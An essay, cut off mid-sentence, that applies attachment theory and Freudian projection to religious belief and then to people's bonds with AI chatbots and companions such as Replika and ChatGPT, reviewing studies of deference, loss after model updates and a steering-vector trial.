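# Attachment and parental projection in human attitudes toward superintelligent AI

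## What does it mean to relate to something as a parent?

Psychologists and philosophers have used the ideas of attachment and parental projection to explain why many believers relate to God much as a child relates to a parent. An attachment is a lasting bond with someone a person turns to for protection and comfort. Parental projection means attributing to another being the power, care or judgment that a child sees in a parent. Neither idea originally concerned machines, but people now consult AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and money worries, and some talk to them as they might to a father or a deity. A superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, would be the extreme case. Nobody has built one, so evidence about how people would relate to it has to come from the study of religion and from how people treat existing AI systems.

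Some users ask present-day chatbots for permission to do everyday things. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from mid-December 2025. In one group of conversations, users called Claude "goddess", "Lord" or "Archangel Michael" and asked its permission for routine things, with phrases such as "may I sleep now". In another, users called it "Daddy" or "Mommy", called themselves "little one", and sought permission for daily activities. Other users, worried about their health, asked "can I eat this" before meals. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the summaries, so the quoted phrases illustrate what users wrote without copying it. Some of the conversations were role play.

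A user who asks Claude for permission to go to sleep doesn't need it, so the request is odd and needs explaining. The user may be frightened and want comfort, think Claude knows best, like taking orders, or be playing a game. "Treating it like a parent" could describe all of these, so the phrase explains very little until we specify which one we mean.

### Attachment

The modern account of what a child wants from a parent comes from the British psychiatrist John Bowlby. In *Attachment and Loss*, Bowlby (1969) argued that a baby's tie to its mother evolved because it kept the young close to adults who could protect them from predators. He rejected the view, held by many earlier psychologists and psychoanalysts, that the tie forms because she feeds the baby. He had three main reasons. Predators are much more likely to seize an animal that has strayed from its group. The young, the sick and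 the pregnant seek closeness most readily. Alarm always triggers this behaviour at high intensity, which would make little sense if its purpose were food.

Bowlby thought a control system, like the one that keeps body temperature steady, produced attachment behaviour. The system responds to signs of danger or distress and to the whereabouts of the person the child relies on. Tiredness, pain, illness, hunger and cold activate it. So do a loud noise, sudden darkness, a rebuff from another child, and a mother who is leaving or pushing the child away, which is why a child who is pushed away often clings harder. The more strongly the system is activated, the closer the contact needed to switch it off. A badly frightened two-year-old needs physical contact, while a mildly uneasy one may only look round to check that the mother is there. Older children and adults can sometimes make do with a phone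 call, a letter or a photograph.

Mary Ainsworth's *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989) distinguishes attachments from other lasting affections. People want to stay near those they love and suffer when a loved one leaves without explanation or dies, but this is also true of close friendships and of a mother's love for her baby. The search for security distinguishes an attachment. The attachment figure is a safe haven, to whom a person turns when afraid or hurt, and a secure base, whose support gives the person confidence to go and do other things. The figure is also irreplaceable, a point retained in Davis and Granqvist's summary of the field, *Attachment, Religion, and Spirituality* (2026).

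Closeness alone is weak evidence of attachment. A child who runs to a playmate, or to his mother for a game, is not showing attachment in Bowlby's sense, because he isn't seeking safety. Even closeness under threat can mislead. Bowlby cites an experiment with girls of about four in which alarming conditions raised their scores for staying close to an adult by half, and the adult was sometimes the mother and sometimes a stranger. Because a scared child will seek comfort from whoever is there, one has to see whom she misses to find out whom she is attached to.

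A good attachment figure also serves as a secure base, which makes a person more independent. This is easy to forget because people tend to picture attachment as clinging. Someone who cannot go to bed without asking first is showing something closer to dependence.

Bowlby also limited attachment to behaviour toward someone "conceived as better able to cope with the current situation", which psychologists usually shorten to "stronger and wiser". A mother's devotion to her baby, however strong, is therefore caregiving rather than attachment, because she doesn't look to the baby for her own safety. A user who worries about hurting a chatbot's feelings and wants to look after it is nearer to the mother's position than to the child's. The roles can change, and Bowlby thought that husbands and wives commonly and healthily trade them.

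On Bowlby's account, children also begin to build working models around the end of the first year, which are expectations of how their mother will behave, how they will behave, and how each will affect the other. A child whose cries reliably bring help comes to expect help and to think himself worth helping. Davis and Granqvist describe two main ways this can go wrong. Some people come to see others as unavailable and themselves as alone but capable, and they shut down their feelings under threat. Others see help as unreliable and doubt that they deserve it, and they become increasingly distressed under threat.

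Researchers usually measure these tendencies in adults with two questionnaire scales, one for attachment anxiety (worry about abandonment) and one for attachment avoidance (discomfort with depending on others). A person who scores low on both counts as secure. The scales describe groups better than individuals, because effects in this research are often small to moderate and, as Davis and Granqvist point out, some people grow up secure despite rather insensitive parents.

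### Projection and transference

Bowlby's theory is mostly about what a person does when afraid, while an older line of thought is about what a person believes. The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach gave the classic statement of it in *Essence of Christianity* (1841), where he argued that believers attribute the qualities of their own nature to a separate being. God's personality, he wrote, is "nothing else than the projected personality of man". Separate chapters treat God as understanding, as moral law and as love. On this account, someone who praises God's mercy is praising a human capacity without recognising it as human. Parents have no special place in the account, because the believer projects human nature in general.

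In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, traced belief in God to the child's relationship with its father. A small child cannot protect itself and looks to its father for protection, though it also fears him. Adults find that they are still helpless against nature, and above all against death, so they turn to a far more powerful father. Freud called this belief an illusion, meaning that people hold it largely because they want it to be true. He allowed that an illusion could turn out to be true, and whether such an origin discredits a belief is a separate question. Parncutt (2019), in *Mother Schema, Obstetric Dilemma, and the Origin of Behavioral Modernity*, instead traces the idea of gods to the infant's picture of its mother, though he concedes that his theory is speculative and hard to falsify.

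Freud saw something similar in psychoanalysis. Patients fell in love with their analysts, dreaded their disapproval or fought them, with an intensity that nothing the analyst had done could explain. He concluded that they were redirecting feelings about someone earlier in their lives, often a parent, which psychoanalysts call transference. Transference is closely related to projection, but the patient transfers a whole relationship, with its old hopes and grievances, to a real person who can answer back.

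Therapy also shows how projection and attachment can coexist. Ainsworth listed therapists, mentors and clergy among the people who may become parent-like attachment figures. She cited Bowlby's view that a therapist should become a secure base from which patients can re-examine their expectations of others. A patient might misread her therapist as a cold, critical father while also relying on him for comfort that he really does provide. The misreading is transference, but the reliance is an attachment, or the start of one, because it would exist even if she saw him accurately.

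The two traditions call for different evidence. In *The role of attachment in personality development and psychopathology*, Bowlby described how Freud came to focus on fantasy and the inner world, whereas Bowlby's own theory gives great weight to what parents actually do. To show that someone is projecting, one needs to know which qualities the person sees in a being and have some reason to think those qualities come from the person and not from the being. The second is hard to establish for God and not much easier for a new kind of machine. Attachment is easier to test, because one can watch what a person does when threatened and what happens when the attachment figure is gone.

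### Five things that people run together

Discussions of AI tend to mix attachment and projection with anthropomorphism, trust and deference. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something that could let one down. Deference is adopting another's judgment in place of one's own because of who gave it. Several of these occur together in an ordinary childhood, when a small child runs to her mother, trusts her and believes what she says, but each can occur without the others.

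People can anthropomorphize something, trust it or defer to it without relating to it as a parent. A driver who curses his car for its spite on a cold morning is anthropomorphizing it, but he only wants it to start. Someone who leaves her house keys with a neighbour trusts him, but she may ignore his opinions and hardly notice when he moves away. A lower-court judge defers to a higher court when she applies its reading of a statute because of where it came from, even though she thinks it mistaken. She doesn't turn to that court for comfort when she is frightened.

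Projection can also be one-sided. For example, a new employee might read her manager's short, neutral emails as a father's disapproval, and may react by avoiding him and doing the opposite of what he suggests. This is not anthropomorphism, because the manager is human.

Attachment is the hardest of the five to isolate, because people usually trust those they run to. But a man may phone his mother first after a car crash even if he stopped believing her promises or taking her advice twenty years ago. Bowlby found a starker case in monkeys, where a juvenile often flees to the same dominant male that threatened it, and punishment appears to strengthen the tie. He also accepted that children direct attachment behaviour at blankets and toys, which cannot protect them and which they presumably do not think are wise.

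He distinguished attachment just as firmly from dependence, which people also confuse with it. A newborn depends on its mother completely but is not yet attached to her. A three-year-old in the care of strangers may remain strongly attached to his mother even though he does not currently depend on her at all. Similarly, a programmer who cannot finish a day's work without an AI system depends on it, but we cannot infer from this whom she turns to when she gets bad news.

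Sharma and colleagues rated attachment, reliance and what they call authority projection on separate scales. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports attachment in one conversation in 1,200 and authority projection in one in 3,900. Anthropic describes authority projection as ranging from treating Claude as a mentor, in mild cases, to treating it as a parent or divine authority in severe ones. Much of this is deference, so the name is a little misleading. A user who tells Claude "you know better than me" may have projected a parent onto it, or may have noticed that it knows more about a subject such as tax law.

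Sharma and colleagues write that children rightly defer to their parents, and that it is common and appropriate for people to treat doctors as authorities. They think deference becomes harmful when it leads someone to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions at odds with their own values.

### Protector, judge and caretaker

Even where the comparison with a parent fits, parents have more than one role. As protectors, they keep the child away from danger. As judges, they decide what the child may do, approve or disapprove, and can punish. As caretakers, they feed and soothe the child and meet needs the child may not know it has. Believers often find all three roles in the God of the Abrahamic religions, whom Davis and Granqvist describe as the ultimate stronger and wiser figure.

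Attachment theory covers the protector and the comforting side of the caretaker in detail, but Ainsworth's criteria include nothing about approval or permission. Accounts of the parent as judge come instead from Feuerbach, who describes God as moral law, and from Freud, who describes the child's fear of the father.

A user who asks Claude "may I sleep now" is treating it as a judge. The question is a sign of deference, but to call it attachment, we would also need to know whether the user turns to Claude when afraid, is hurt by its absence, and finds the rest of the day easier to face after talking to it. Whether any AI system can meet those tests is an empirical question.

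Superintelligence would separate the parental roles further. Such a system would by definition be more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task, so someone who called it cleverer than themselves would be right, and nobody would need to look to that person's childhood for an explanation. But the system could have all that ability without any wish to protect people or any standing to judge them. A person who saw it as a protector or judge because of its intelligence alone would be projecting those roles onto it.

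## What has research on God as an attachment figure found?

Psychologists have been testing whether God can be an attachment figure since 1990, when Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver published a study of believers' bonds with God. Pehr Granqvist has done much of the work since. The claim is about how believers experience God and what they do when they are frightened, so it could be true whether or not God exists. It fits Christians, Jews and Muslims most easily, because their traditions describe a God a person can have a relationship with. Davis and Granqvist think that many followers of Hinduism, Daoism and New Age spirituality form similar bonds.

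### Does God meet the tests?

Granqvist, Mikulincer and Shaver argue in *Religion as attachment* that believers' relationships with God meet the definition of an attachment. The evidence is better for some parts of the definition than for others.

Believers cannot follow God as a child follows its mother, so they seek closeness through prayer, worship and going to a church, mosque or temple. Freund, Fuchshuber and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between attachment, primary emotions and positive/negative spirituality*, point out that people at prayer may raise their arms, like a small child who wants its mother to lift it. Cherniak, Mikulincer and colleagues (2021), in *Attachment theory and religion*, cite brain imaging which suggests that religious people experience private prayer as a conversation with someone. But people also talk to friends and shopkeepers, and seeking closeness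 is as weak a sign of attachment in believers as it is in children.

There is more evidence that God serves as a safe haven. Davis and Granqvist cite studies that followed people after natural disasters, terrorist attacks and bereavement, and found that they turned to God for comfort. In Finland, a highly secular country, 40% of schoolchildren said they felt especially close to God when they were lonely or thought they were in danger. Widowhood is a particularly good test because a spouse is usually an adult's main attachment figure, and someone who has lost one has a reason to look for another. Brown and colleagues (2004) followed older people who had recently lost a spouse. Both securely and insecurely attached people became more religious, and the insecure gained more from it in mental health and recovery from grief. But churches also offer widowed people company and practical help, so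 some of the benefit may have come from the congregation.

An attachment figure should also make people bolder. Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) found across seven studies that reminders of God made people more willing to take risks that were not morally dubious, especially if they already felt secure with God. Among adults with a serious disease, those who felt secure with God were the most likely to show a "fighting spirit", while those who felt insecure tended toward hopelessness. Cherniak and colleagues also cite a study in which people with a secure bond explored theological questions more and tolerated other views better, while holding firmly to their own beliefs. Obedience alone would not predict these results, because a person who merely submits to God has no particular reason to become more curious.

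Separation from God and the loss of God are the hardest to study. Believers report times when God seems absent, and they respond with distress, anger or grief. Mother Teresa's private letters, published after her death, describe such an absence lasting from 1948 until she died in 1997, with only brief relief. In one letter she wrote, "I call, I cling, I want," and said that no one answered. But Cherniak and colleagues still listed how people experience separation from God and the loss of God among the field's unanswered questions. Researchers can study a child's response to separation by asking the mother to leave the room for three minutes, but they can't arrange a separation from God. Losing one's faith also differs from bereavement, because the former believer may conclude that God never existed.

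Huguelet, Mohr and colleagues (2015), in *Attachment and coping in psychosis in relation to spiritual figures*, looked for all of these signs in interviews with 28 patients with psychosis and 18 people without it in Geneva. For 32 of the 46, God or another spiritual figure functioned as an attachment figure. One patient said of God, "I could not live without him anymore". Another was afraid of asking for help too often in case God got tired of him. A third wanted God's help but had no wish to be close to him, and a fourth wouldn't care if God disappeared. The team had hoped to include some patients who were not religious but found none, so everyone in the study was religious. About two-thirds of these religious people were therefore attached to a spiritual figure, and the rest believed or practised without such an attachment.

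### Correspondence and compensation

Suppose a woman grew up with cold, unreliable parents. Kirkpatrick and Shaver proposed two ways this might affect her relationship with God. On the correspondence hypothesis, she has learned that others are unreliable, so she will expect the same of God and see him as distant or harsh. On the compensation hypothesis, she still needs someone to turn to, so she will look to God for what her parents did not give her.

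Kirkpatrick and Shaver found support for both of these seemingly rival predictions in a single dataset. In 1990 they reported that adults who remembered a cold, distant relationship with their mothers were the most religious and the most likely to picture God as loving, which fits compensation. In 1992 they reported that people who were secure with their romantic partners had the strongest religious commitment and the most loving picture of God, which fits correspondence.

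Attachment theory can explain opposite results, which is awkward for the theory. If insecure people turn to God, compensation explains it, and if they avoid God, correspondence does. Davis and Granqvist concede that almost any result except no relationship between attachment and religion would have counted as a success for the theory.

Granqvist and Hagekull proposed a correction in 1999 that takes the parents' own religion into account. Children who feel secure with their parents tend to adopt their parents' outlook. Secure children of devout parents should therefore become devout and feel secure with God, and secure children of atheists should grow up to be atheists with no bond to God. They called this socialized correspondence. It is an improvement because a finding that secure children of atheists tend to become religious would count against it.

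The evidence so far mostly supports the idea that securely attached people tend to adopt their parents' level of religiousness. Cherniak and colleagues report that, among people with very religious parents, those who remember responsive care are more religious than those who do not. In a study of adult Jews who had become religious or left religion, those who were more securely attached tended to move toward their parents' level of observance. Those high in attachment anxiety changed more suddenly and were more likely to reject their parents' level of observance.

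The evidence for compensation is strongest for sudden conversions. In *Religious conversion and perceived childhood attachment*, Granqvist and Kirkpatrick pooled 11 questionnaire studies with 1,465 participants from several countries. Sudden converts were more likely to remember insecure childhoods, while people whose religion had changed gradually were more likely to remember secure ones. The effects were small to medium. Sudden conversions often happen at a difficult time, such as after a romantic breakup. Converts may remember their old lives as worse than they were because this fits a story of being rescued. However, studies that followed people over time or used long interviews about childhood point the same way, so biased memory is less likely to be the whole explanation.

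Cherniak and colleagues acknowledge that there is little support for compensation outside conversion. No one has systematically tested whether an insecure person can become secure through a relationship with God. Granqvist suspects that this happens only occasionally, because old expectations linger. In Geneva, Huguelet and colleagues found signs of compensation in only 7 of the 32 people who had an attachment to a spiritual figure. The two hypotheses may therefore apply at different times. A bad childhood could make someone more likely to turn to God in a crisis, but also make it harder to feel safe with him afterwards.

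Davis and Granqvist now treat correspondence, socialized correspondence and compensation as three processes that can operate in the same person. They also extend compensation to anyone under enough stress, however secure. I think this is probably right, but it brings back some of the old problem of explaining outcomes without being able to predict them. They use Abraham Lincoln as an example. Lincoln had a violent father and became an angry young atheist, which they read as correspondence. He lost two sons and returned to his dead mother's Christianity, which they read as compensation along with a return to what she had taught him. Each step makes sense in hindsight, but nobody could have used the theory in 1840 to predict whether he would return to Christianity.

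It would also be surprising if childhood attachment predicted people's attachment to God much better than it predicts their attachment to friends and spouses. A person's attachment to one human being is only modestly related to their attachment to another, with correlations usually between .10 and .30. Even at .30, attachment to one person accounts for just 9% of the variation in attachment to another.

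### Words too brief to notice

Most of this research asks people about their faith and childhood, and they may give answers that flatter them. Correlations also can't show that fear causes people to turn to God. To avoid both problems, some psychologists use subliminal priming, in which they flash words on a screen too briefly for people to notice and then measure what changes.

Mikulincer, Gillath and Shaver (2002) studied human attachment figures in *Activation of the Attachment System in Adulthood*. One of their measures was a lexical decision task, in which people judge whether a string of letters is a real word. A faster answer means the idea was already close to mind. Across three studies, hidden threat words brought attachment figures closer to mind. The team compared these figures with other close people and with acquaintances, which matters because a threat might make someone think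 of everybody they know.

Birgegard and Granqvist applied the method to God in three Swedish experiments, published in 2004. In two of them, with 29 and 89 participants, the hidden message concerned separation from God. In the third, with 47 participants, it concerned separation from the participant's mother. There were only hints that these messages drew people in general closer to God. It was clearer that, after the separation message, people who remembered secure relationships with their parents turned toward God, while those who remembered insecure ones turned away. This favours the correspondence hypothesis, since the compensation hypothesis predicts that people with the least secure relationships with their parents would turn toward God most.

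*Experimental findings on god as an attachment figure* (Granqvist, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2012) reports four studies with Israeli Jews, three of which used hidden primes. Threat words made people quicker to recognise words related to God. The word "God" made them quicker to recognise positive words associated with a secure base. A religious symbol made them like neutral material better. These effects were all weaker in people high in attachment avoidance, but mostly did not depend on how religious a person was.

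That last detail is hard to interpret. It might mean that people turn to God under threat whatever they say they believe, or that people in a religious culture associate danger with God because they have heard so many prayers about it, whether or not God comforts them. Recognising a word a fraction of a second faster shows that the idea came to mind, but not whether the person felt any safer.

These experiments also need repeating. Priming has a poor record in social psychology, and several famous effects failed to appear when other laboratories repeated the studies. The smallest Swedish experiment had 29 participants, roughly 15 in each condition, and its main finding depended on differences within those groups. With so few people, a chance result can easily look like a large effect.

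The pattern has appeared in Swedish Christians, in Israeli Jews and in Swedish children aged five to seven, who sensed God as closer when something activated their need for a caregiver. This is somewhat reassuring, though Granqvist co-authored all three sets of studies. A separate team, Kupor and colleagues, studied risk-taking, but their work tested God's role as a secure base rather than what people do when threatened.

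### Loving, distant and punishing Gods

Researchers most often assess what kind of bond a believer has with God by adapting the questionnaires they use for human relationships. Beck and McDonald's Attachment to God Inventory has 28 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Half measure anxiety ("I worry a lot about my relationship with God") and half measure avoidance ("I just don't feel a deep need to be close to God").

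Some of these statements fit attachment theory better than others. Agreeing that "I am completely dependent on God for everything in my life" lowers a person's avoidance score and so moves them toward the secure end, which fits poorly with Bowlby's distinction between attachment and dependence. The statement about feeling no deep need for God is ambiguous, because it would apply equally to someone defensively keeping God away and someone with little interest in religion.

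Other questionnaires measure God images, meaning the kind of being a person takes God to be, such as loving, distant, controlling or quick to punish. Researchers distinguish what someone believes as doctrine from how God feels to them in daily life. A man may affirm every Sunday that God forgives him and still expect punishment. A questionnaire can easily record the doctrine instead of the feeling. The Religious Attachment Interview, which Granqvist developed with Mary Main, is designed to avoid this by assessing how coherently people talk about their relationship with God, though Davis and Granqvist say it still needs proper validation.

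God can resemble a bad parent as well as a good one. Freund and colleagues note that he may punish people for their sins, be indifferent to them, or abandon them, as in damnation. On the correspondence hypothesis, people with harsh or absent parents should be more likely to see him this way, and people who are insecure with God do tend to describe him as authoritarian, judging or distant. But seeing God as a judge isn't always a sign of insecurity, since many religions teach that he judges, and a child can feel safe with a mother who punishes him for breaking rules. Security depends on whether the believer expects God to help when needed.

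People who are insecure in their relationship with God tend to report more depression, anxiety, loneliness and substance use, and lower self-esteem. A study that Davis and Granqvist cite found that people who were anxious about their relationship with God were also more ready to accept outside influence on their behaviour, which bears directly on deference. A meta-analysis described in *Associations between Attachment to God representations and distress*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, found medium-sized links between positive views of God and well-being, and between most negative views of God and distress.

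It is much less clear whether insecurity with God leads to poor mental health or the other way around. Cherniak and colleagues cite a study of 531 people in which insecurity with God preceded worse mental health, even after accounting for insecurity with other people. But they also cite a study of Belgian nursing home residents in which depressed feelings preceded insecurity with God. Both could be right, since feeling abandoned by God may cause depression as well as result from it.

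Insecure attachment to God may also be linked to depression through divine struggles, such as feeling angry at God or punished by him. In *The Links Between Insecure Attachment to God, Divine Struggles, and Happiness*, Sasson Shoshan, Chaki-Binon and Abu-Raiya (2024) surveyed 340 Israeli Jews and Muslims who believed in God. Neither anxiety nor avoidance toward God was directly linked to depression or happiness, but both were associated with divine struggles, which were associated with depression. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it can't establish that insecure attachment led to the struggles or that the struggles led to depression.

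### The brain-injury study

A recent study shows that some of the evidence for correspondence is fragile. *Attachment style and its impact on connection to God* (Cohen-Zimerman, Cristofori and colleagues, 2025) studied 150 male American veterans of the Vietnam War, 119 of whom had penetrating brain injuries. Each man picked which of four short descriptions of how people behave in close relationships suited him best. The 57 who chose the secure description scored higher on three questionnaires about their connection to God than the 93 who chose an insecure one.

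The difference was small. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores, and its p-value of .041 was just under the usual threshold of .05. The team also calculated a Bayes factor of 0.618, which means the data were about 1.6 times as likely if there was no difference between the groups as if there was one. None of the three questionnaires showed a significant difference on its own. One of them asked how much the men's parents had emphasised religion, which is an odd measure of a man's own connection to God. The men also rated their security on a separate, continuous scale, and these ratings had almost no relationship with their scores on any of the three questionnaires.

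Another result from the same men seems more reliable. Those who described themselves as dismissing (self-reliant and wary of intimacy) scored lower on all three questionnaires, with correlations between −.23 and −.29. This agrees with the Israeli experiments, in which thoughts of God also came to mind less readily for avoidant people. The conclusion that people who dislike relying on others also tend not to rely on God is therefore better supported.

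The brain scans add little for now. Damage to part of the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, was associated with a stronger connection to God in the secure men but not in the insecure men. But Cohen-Zimerman and colleagues tested many points across the brain without correcting for the number of tests, as they acknowledge, and some of their clusters were tiny. They also analysed the secure and insecure men separately, and an effect that is statistically significant in only one group may still be about the same size in both.

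### Objections and replies

The most common criticism of this research is that it relies on what people report about themselves. A gloomy person may give gloomy answers about her mother, God and her own mood, so the three will correlate even if none affects the others. Cherniak and colleagues accept this criticism and add that many samples are small and chosen for convenience. Some studies avoid the self-report problem, however. Researchers in Italy interviewed mothers about their own childhoods, separately measured how close the mothers' children felt God to be, and found that the children of secure mothers felt God to be closer. One person's mood can't explain that result, because the measures came from different people, although secure mothers may also talk about God differently at home.

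Some evidence suggests that the theory applies beyond Western Christians, which partly answers another objection critics can raise. Sasson Shoshan and colleagues found the same pattern of links among Jews and Muslims. Hiebler-Ragger, Kamble and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between existential well-being and mood-related psychiatric burden*, surveyed 443 young Indians with a Hindu upbringing. Those who were more insecure with other people reported less religious and spiritual well-being, with correlations of about −.25. The study did not measure attachment to God, so this support is indirect.

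The Indian study also compared its participants with a mostly Austrian group of young adults with a Catholic upbringing. The Indians were more avoidant in close relationships but scored far higher on religious well-being. If personal insecurity were the main thing keeping people from God, we would expect them to score lower. Within each group, secure people were somewhat more at ease with religion, but the culture a person grew up in seems to have mattered much more. This is consistent with socialized correspondence, which gives upbringing a large role, and it is a reason to be cautious about explaining a whole society's religion by its members' childhoods.

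A tougher test would be to change people's attachments and see whether their bond with God changes too. Davis and Granqvist count only about a dozen studies of whether therapy or religious programmes can do this, most with serious weaknesses. Several reported improvements but had no control group. In a small trial, Rasar and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 30 Christian students to group therapy, group Bible study or a waiting list. Neither programme changed the students' images of God or made them less insecure with him, though students in both programmes came to feel more loved by God. With about ten people in each group, the trial could have missed a real effect.

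The deepest objection is that God is only a symbolic attachment figure, since he cannot physically pick anyone up. Sasson Shoshan and colleagues note that scholars in the field use the word "symbolic" themselves, and compare God with the imaginary companions of childhood. But they add that children outgrow imaginary companions, while adults in most cultures continue to take God seriously.

The defenders reply that all attachment becomes partly symbolic as people grow up. A toddler needs his mother in the room, but a ten-year-old can often calm himself by thinking of her, and a widow may take comfort from imagining what her husband would have said. On this view, attachment to an invisible God is a more extreme version of something everyone learns to do. Davis and Granqvist add that children begin to form bonds with unseen figures only after they can hold an absent person in mind and imagine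 what that person is thinking, as we would expect if the bond depends on those abilities.

I find this convincing as an explanation of how people can feel attached to someone they cannot see, but less convincing as evidence that the bond works like one with a parent. The ten-year-old's picture of his mother comes from years of dealing with her, and if it is wrong, she can act in ways that show him so. A believer has to decide for herself what God's silence means. Mother Teresa experienced it for years as rejection, and late in life, though the silence had not changed, she seems to have come to see it as an expression of Christ's love.

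## Can an AI system be an attachment figure?

In some ways, a chatbot seems better suited than God to be an attachment figure. It answers in words, within seconds and usually kindly, so users don't have to interpret its silence. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that some chatbots already qualify. These are AI companions, which companies design for lasting emotional relationships rather than for tasks. He argues that their users show all four signs of attachment: they stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and use it as a secure base.

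Other researchers think nobody has shown this. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, accept an earlier verdict that no current relationship between a person and a robot qualifies as an attachment. They propose four questions to ask about any bond with an artificial agent:

- Is there a lasting tie that matters to the person, leads them to seek contact, and hurts when something interrupts it?
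- Does the person prefer this particular agent to an equally good alternative?
- Does the agent regulate the person's body, for example by damping the response to stress?
- Does the person seek out this agent when threatened, and explore more freely when it is available?

Researchers can claim attachment only if the answer to every question except the one about the body is yes. Khan and Blagrove also want researchers to record "not tested" separately from "not met", because researchers can't learn whom people turn to when frightened if no one in the study was frightened. They cite as a precedent the research on God, in which Granqvist and his colleagues kept Ainsworth's criteria fixed and asked whether God met them.

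A review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* came to a similar conclusion from 12 studies published or posted between 2010 and 2025. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors found bonds that mattered to people, but no study that established attachment or addiction. They complain that researchers use clinical words loosely and lump together care robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models. The review is itself limited because the records of its original database search did not survive. The team had to check its sources again and calls the resulting set non-exhaustive. The review's conclusion that these 12 studies don't demonstrate attachment is not evidence that attachment is absent.

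### Staying close

The evidence that people stay close to AI companions is fairly good. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 users of Replika, a popular companion app, who talked to it daily, for minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others talked to it at lunch or before bed.

Replika users also say they feel close to it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 users recruited from Reddit forums about the app. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and they felt closer only to a close family member. But the sample was unusual. These users felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests they had rather limited social lives. In a similar survey that De Freitas describes, users of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, ranked it below every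 human relationship.

Closeness was weak evidence of attachment in children and in believers, and it is weaker still for a phone app. Someone may open ChatGPT forty times a day because their job requires it. Khan and Blagrove therefore want proof that people seek the contact voluntarily and that it continues after the novelty wears off. Much of the literature cannot provide this. In a review they discuss, 16 of 30 studies of human-robot attachment ran for less than a day. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports a study whose researchers concluded that the bond rests more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

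### When the chatbot changes

Companies change their chatbots without asking users, so researchers can study separation on a scale impossible with parents or God. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote that they felt rejected and heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

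De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February of that year. Posts rose from about 93 a day to 374 and became more negative. No such shift occurred in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. The team read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. In 60 of them, users linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and in the other 40 to its total loss. Mentions of mental health problems rose from 4 posts to 63. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321, so many users were also reacting as customers who had lost something they paid for.

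*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the published version of this research, which covers 54,861 posts and adds a second case. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and flattered users less. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the month after the change, compared with a rise from 13% to 38% for Replika. Users of both said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, as did about 15% of such ChatGPT posts. These figures are based on the words people used, not on clinical assessments, and people who post on such forums are probably heavier users than most.

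People who are angry about losing a product can sound as if they are grieving, so De Freitas and colleagues tried to measure grief and disappointment separately. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing their Replika companion, a pet, and a favourite app, brand, car, game character and voice assistant. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above everything else, including a favourite brand (47). However, users expected losing Replika to be no more disappointing than losing a favourite app. If they had used the mourning questions only to express annoyance, the two scales should have shown the same pattern. But the users were predicting their grief, and people often predict their feelings badly. The team also recruited through Replika's official channels with the help of its chief executive, which probably brought in the app's most devoted users.

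Another experiment tested whether a change in the companion causes the grief by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 for mourning, against 8 for those who imagined no change. An option to restore the old companion lowered the score to 39. Random assignment makes the causal claim sound, but again only for imagined losses.

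Users react to losing an AI companion in different ways. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), users who believed that a change was reversible often got stuck trying to fix the companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users held digital funerals. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* summarises a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches destroyed trust and led people to give up the relationship. Bowlby's rejected child clings harder, and users who keep trying to fix their companions resemble that child more than those who leave do.

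Grief also doesn't show that a lost companion was an attachment figure, since people grieve for friends, pets and children. It does suggest that the companion was hard to replace, which is one of Ainsworth's requirements. Khan and Blagrove give examples involving robots. Bomb disposal operators have sometimes refused an identical new robot and asked for their own to be repaired. After Sony stopped supporting its robot dog AIBO in 2014, owners paid others to keep their old dogs running instead of buying newer models.

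Researchers could test this directly with software by copying a companion, giving the copy the original's memories, and seeing whether the user accepts it. Khan and Blagrove would expect a person with a truly selective bond to still prefer the original. That standard seems too strict for chatbots, because Replika users never deal with one particular machine. The people in the loss studies missed their companion's manner and the history they shared with it, both of which a perfect copy would have.

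### Growing attachment, fading enjoyment

Unlike the loss studies, a randomized trial can show whether companions make people attached or whether people who attach easily choose companions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of the same language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To make the versions, they trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity to make it behave more like a friend, or subtract to make it colder. The friendlier versions joked, claimed experiences and feelings, and showed interest in the user. The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a model that could or could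 not draw on their earlier conversations.

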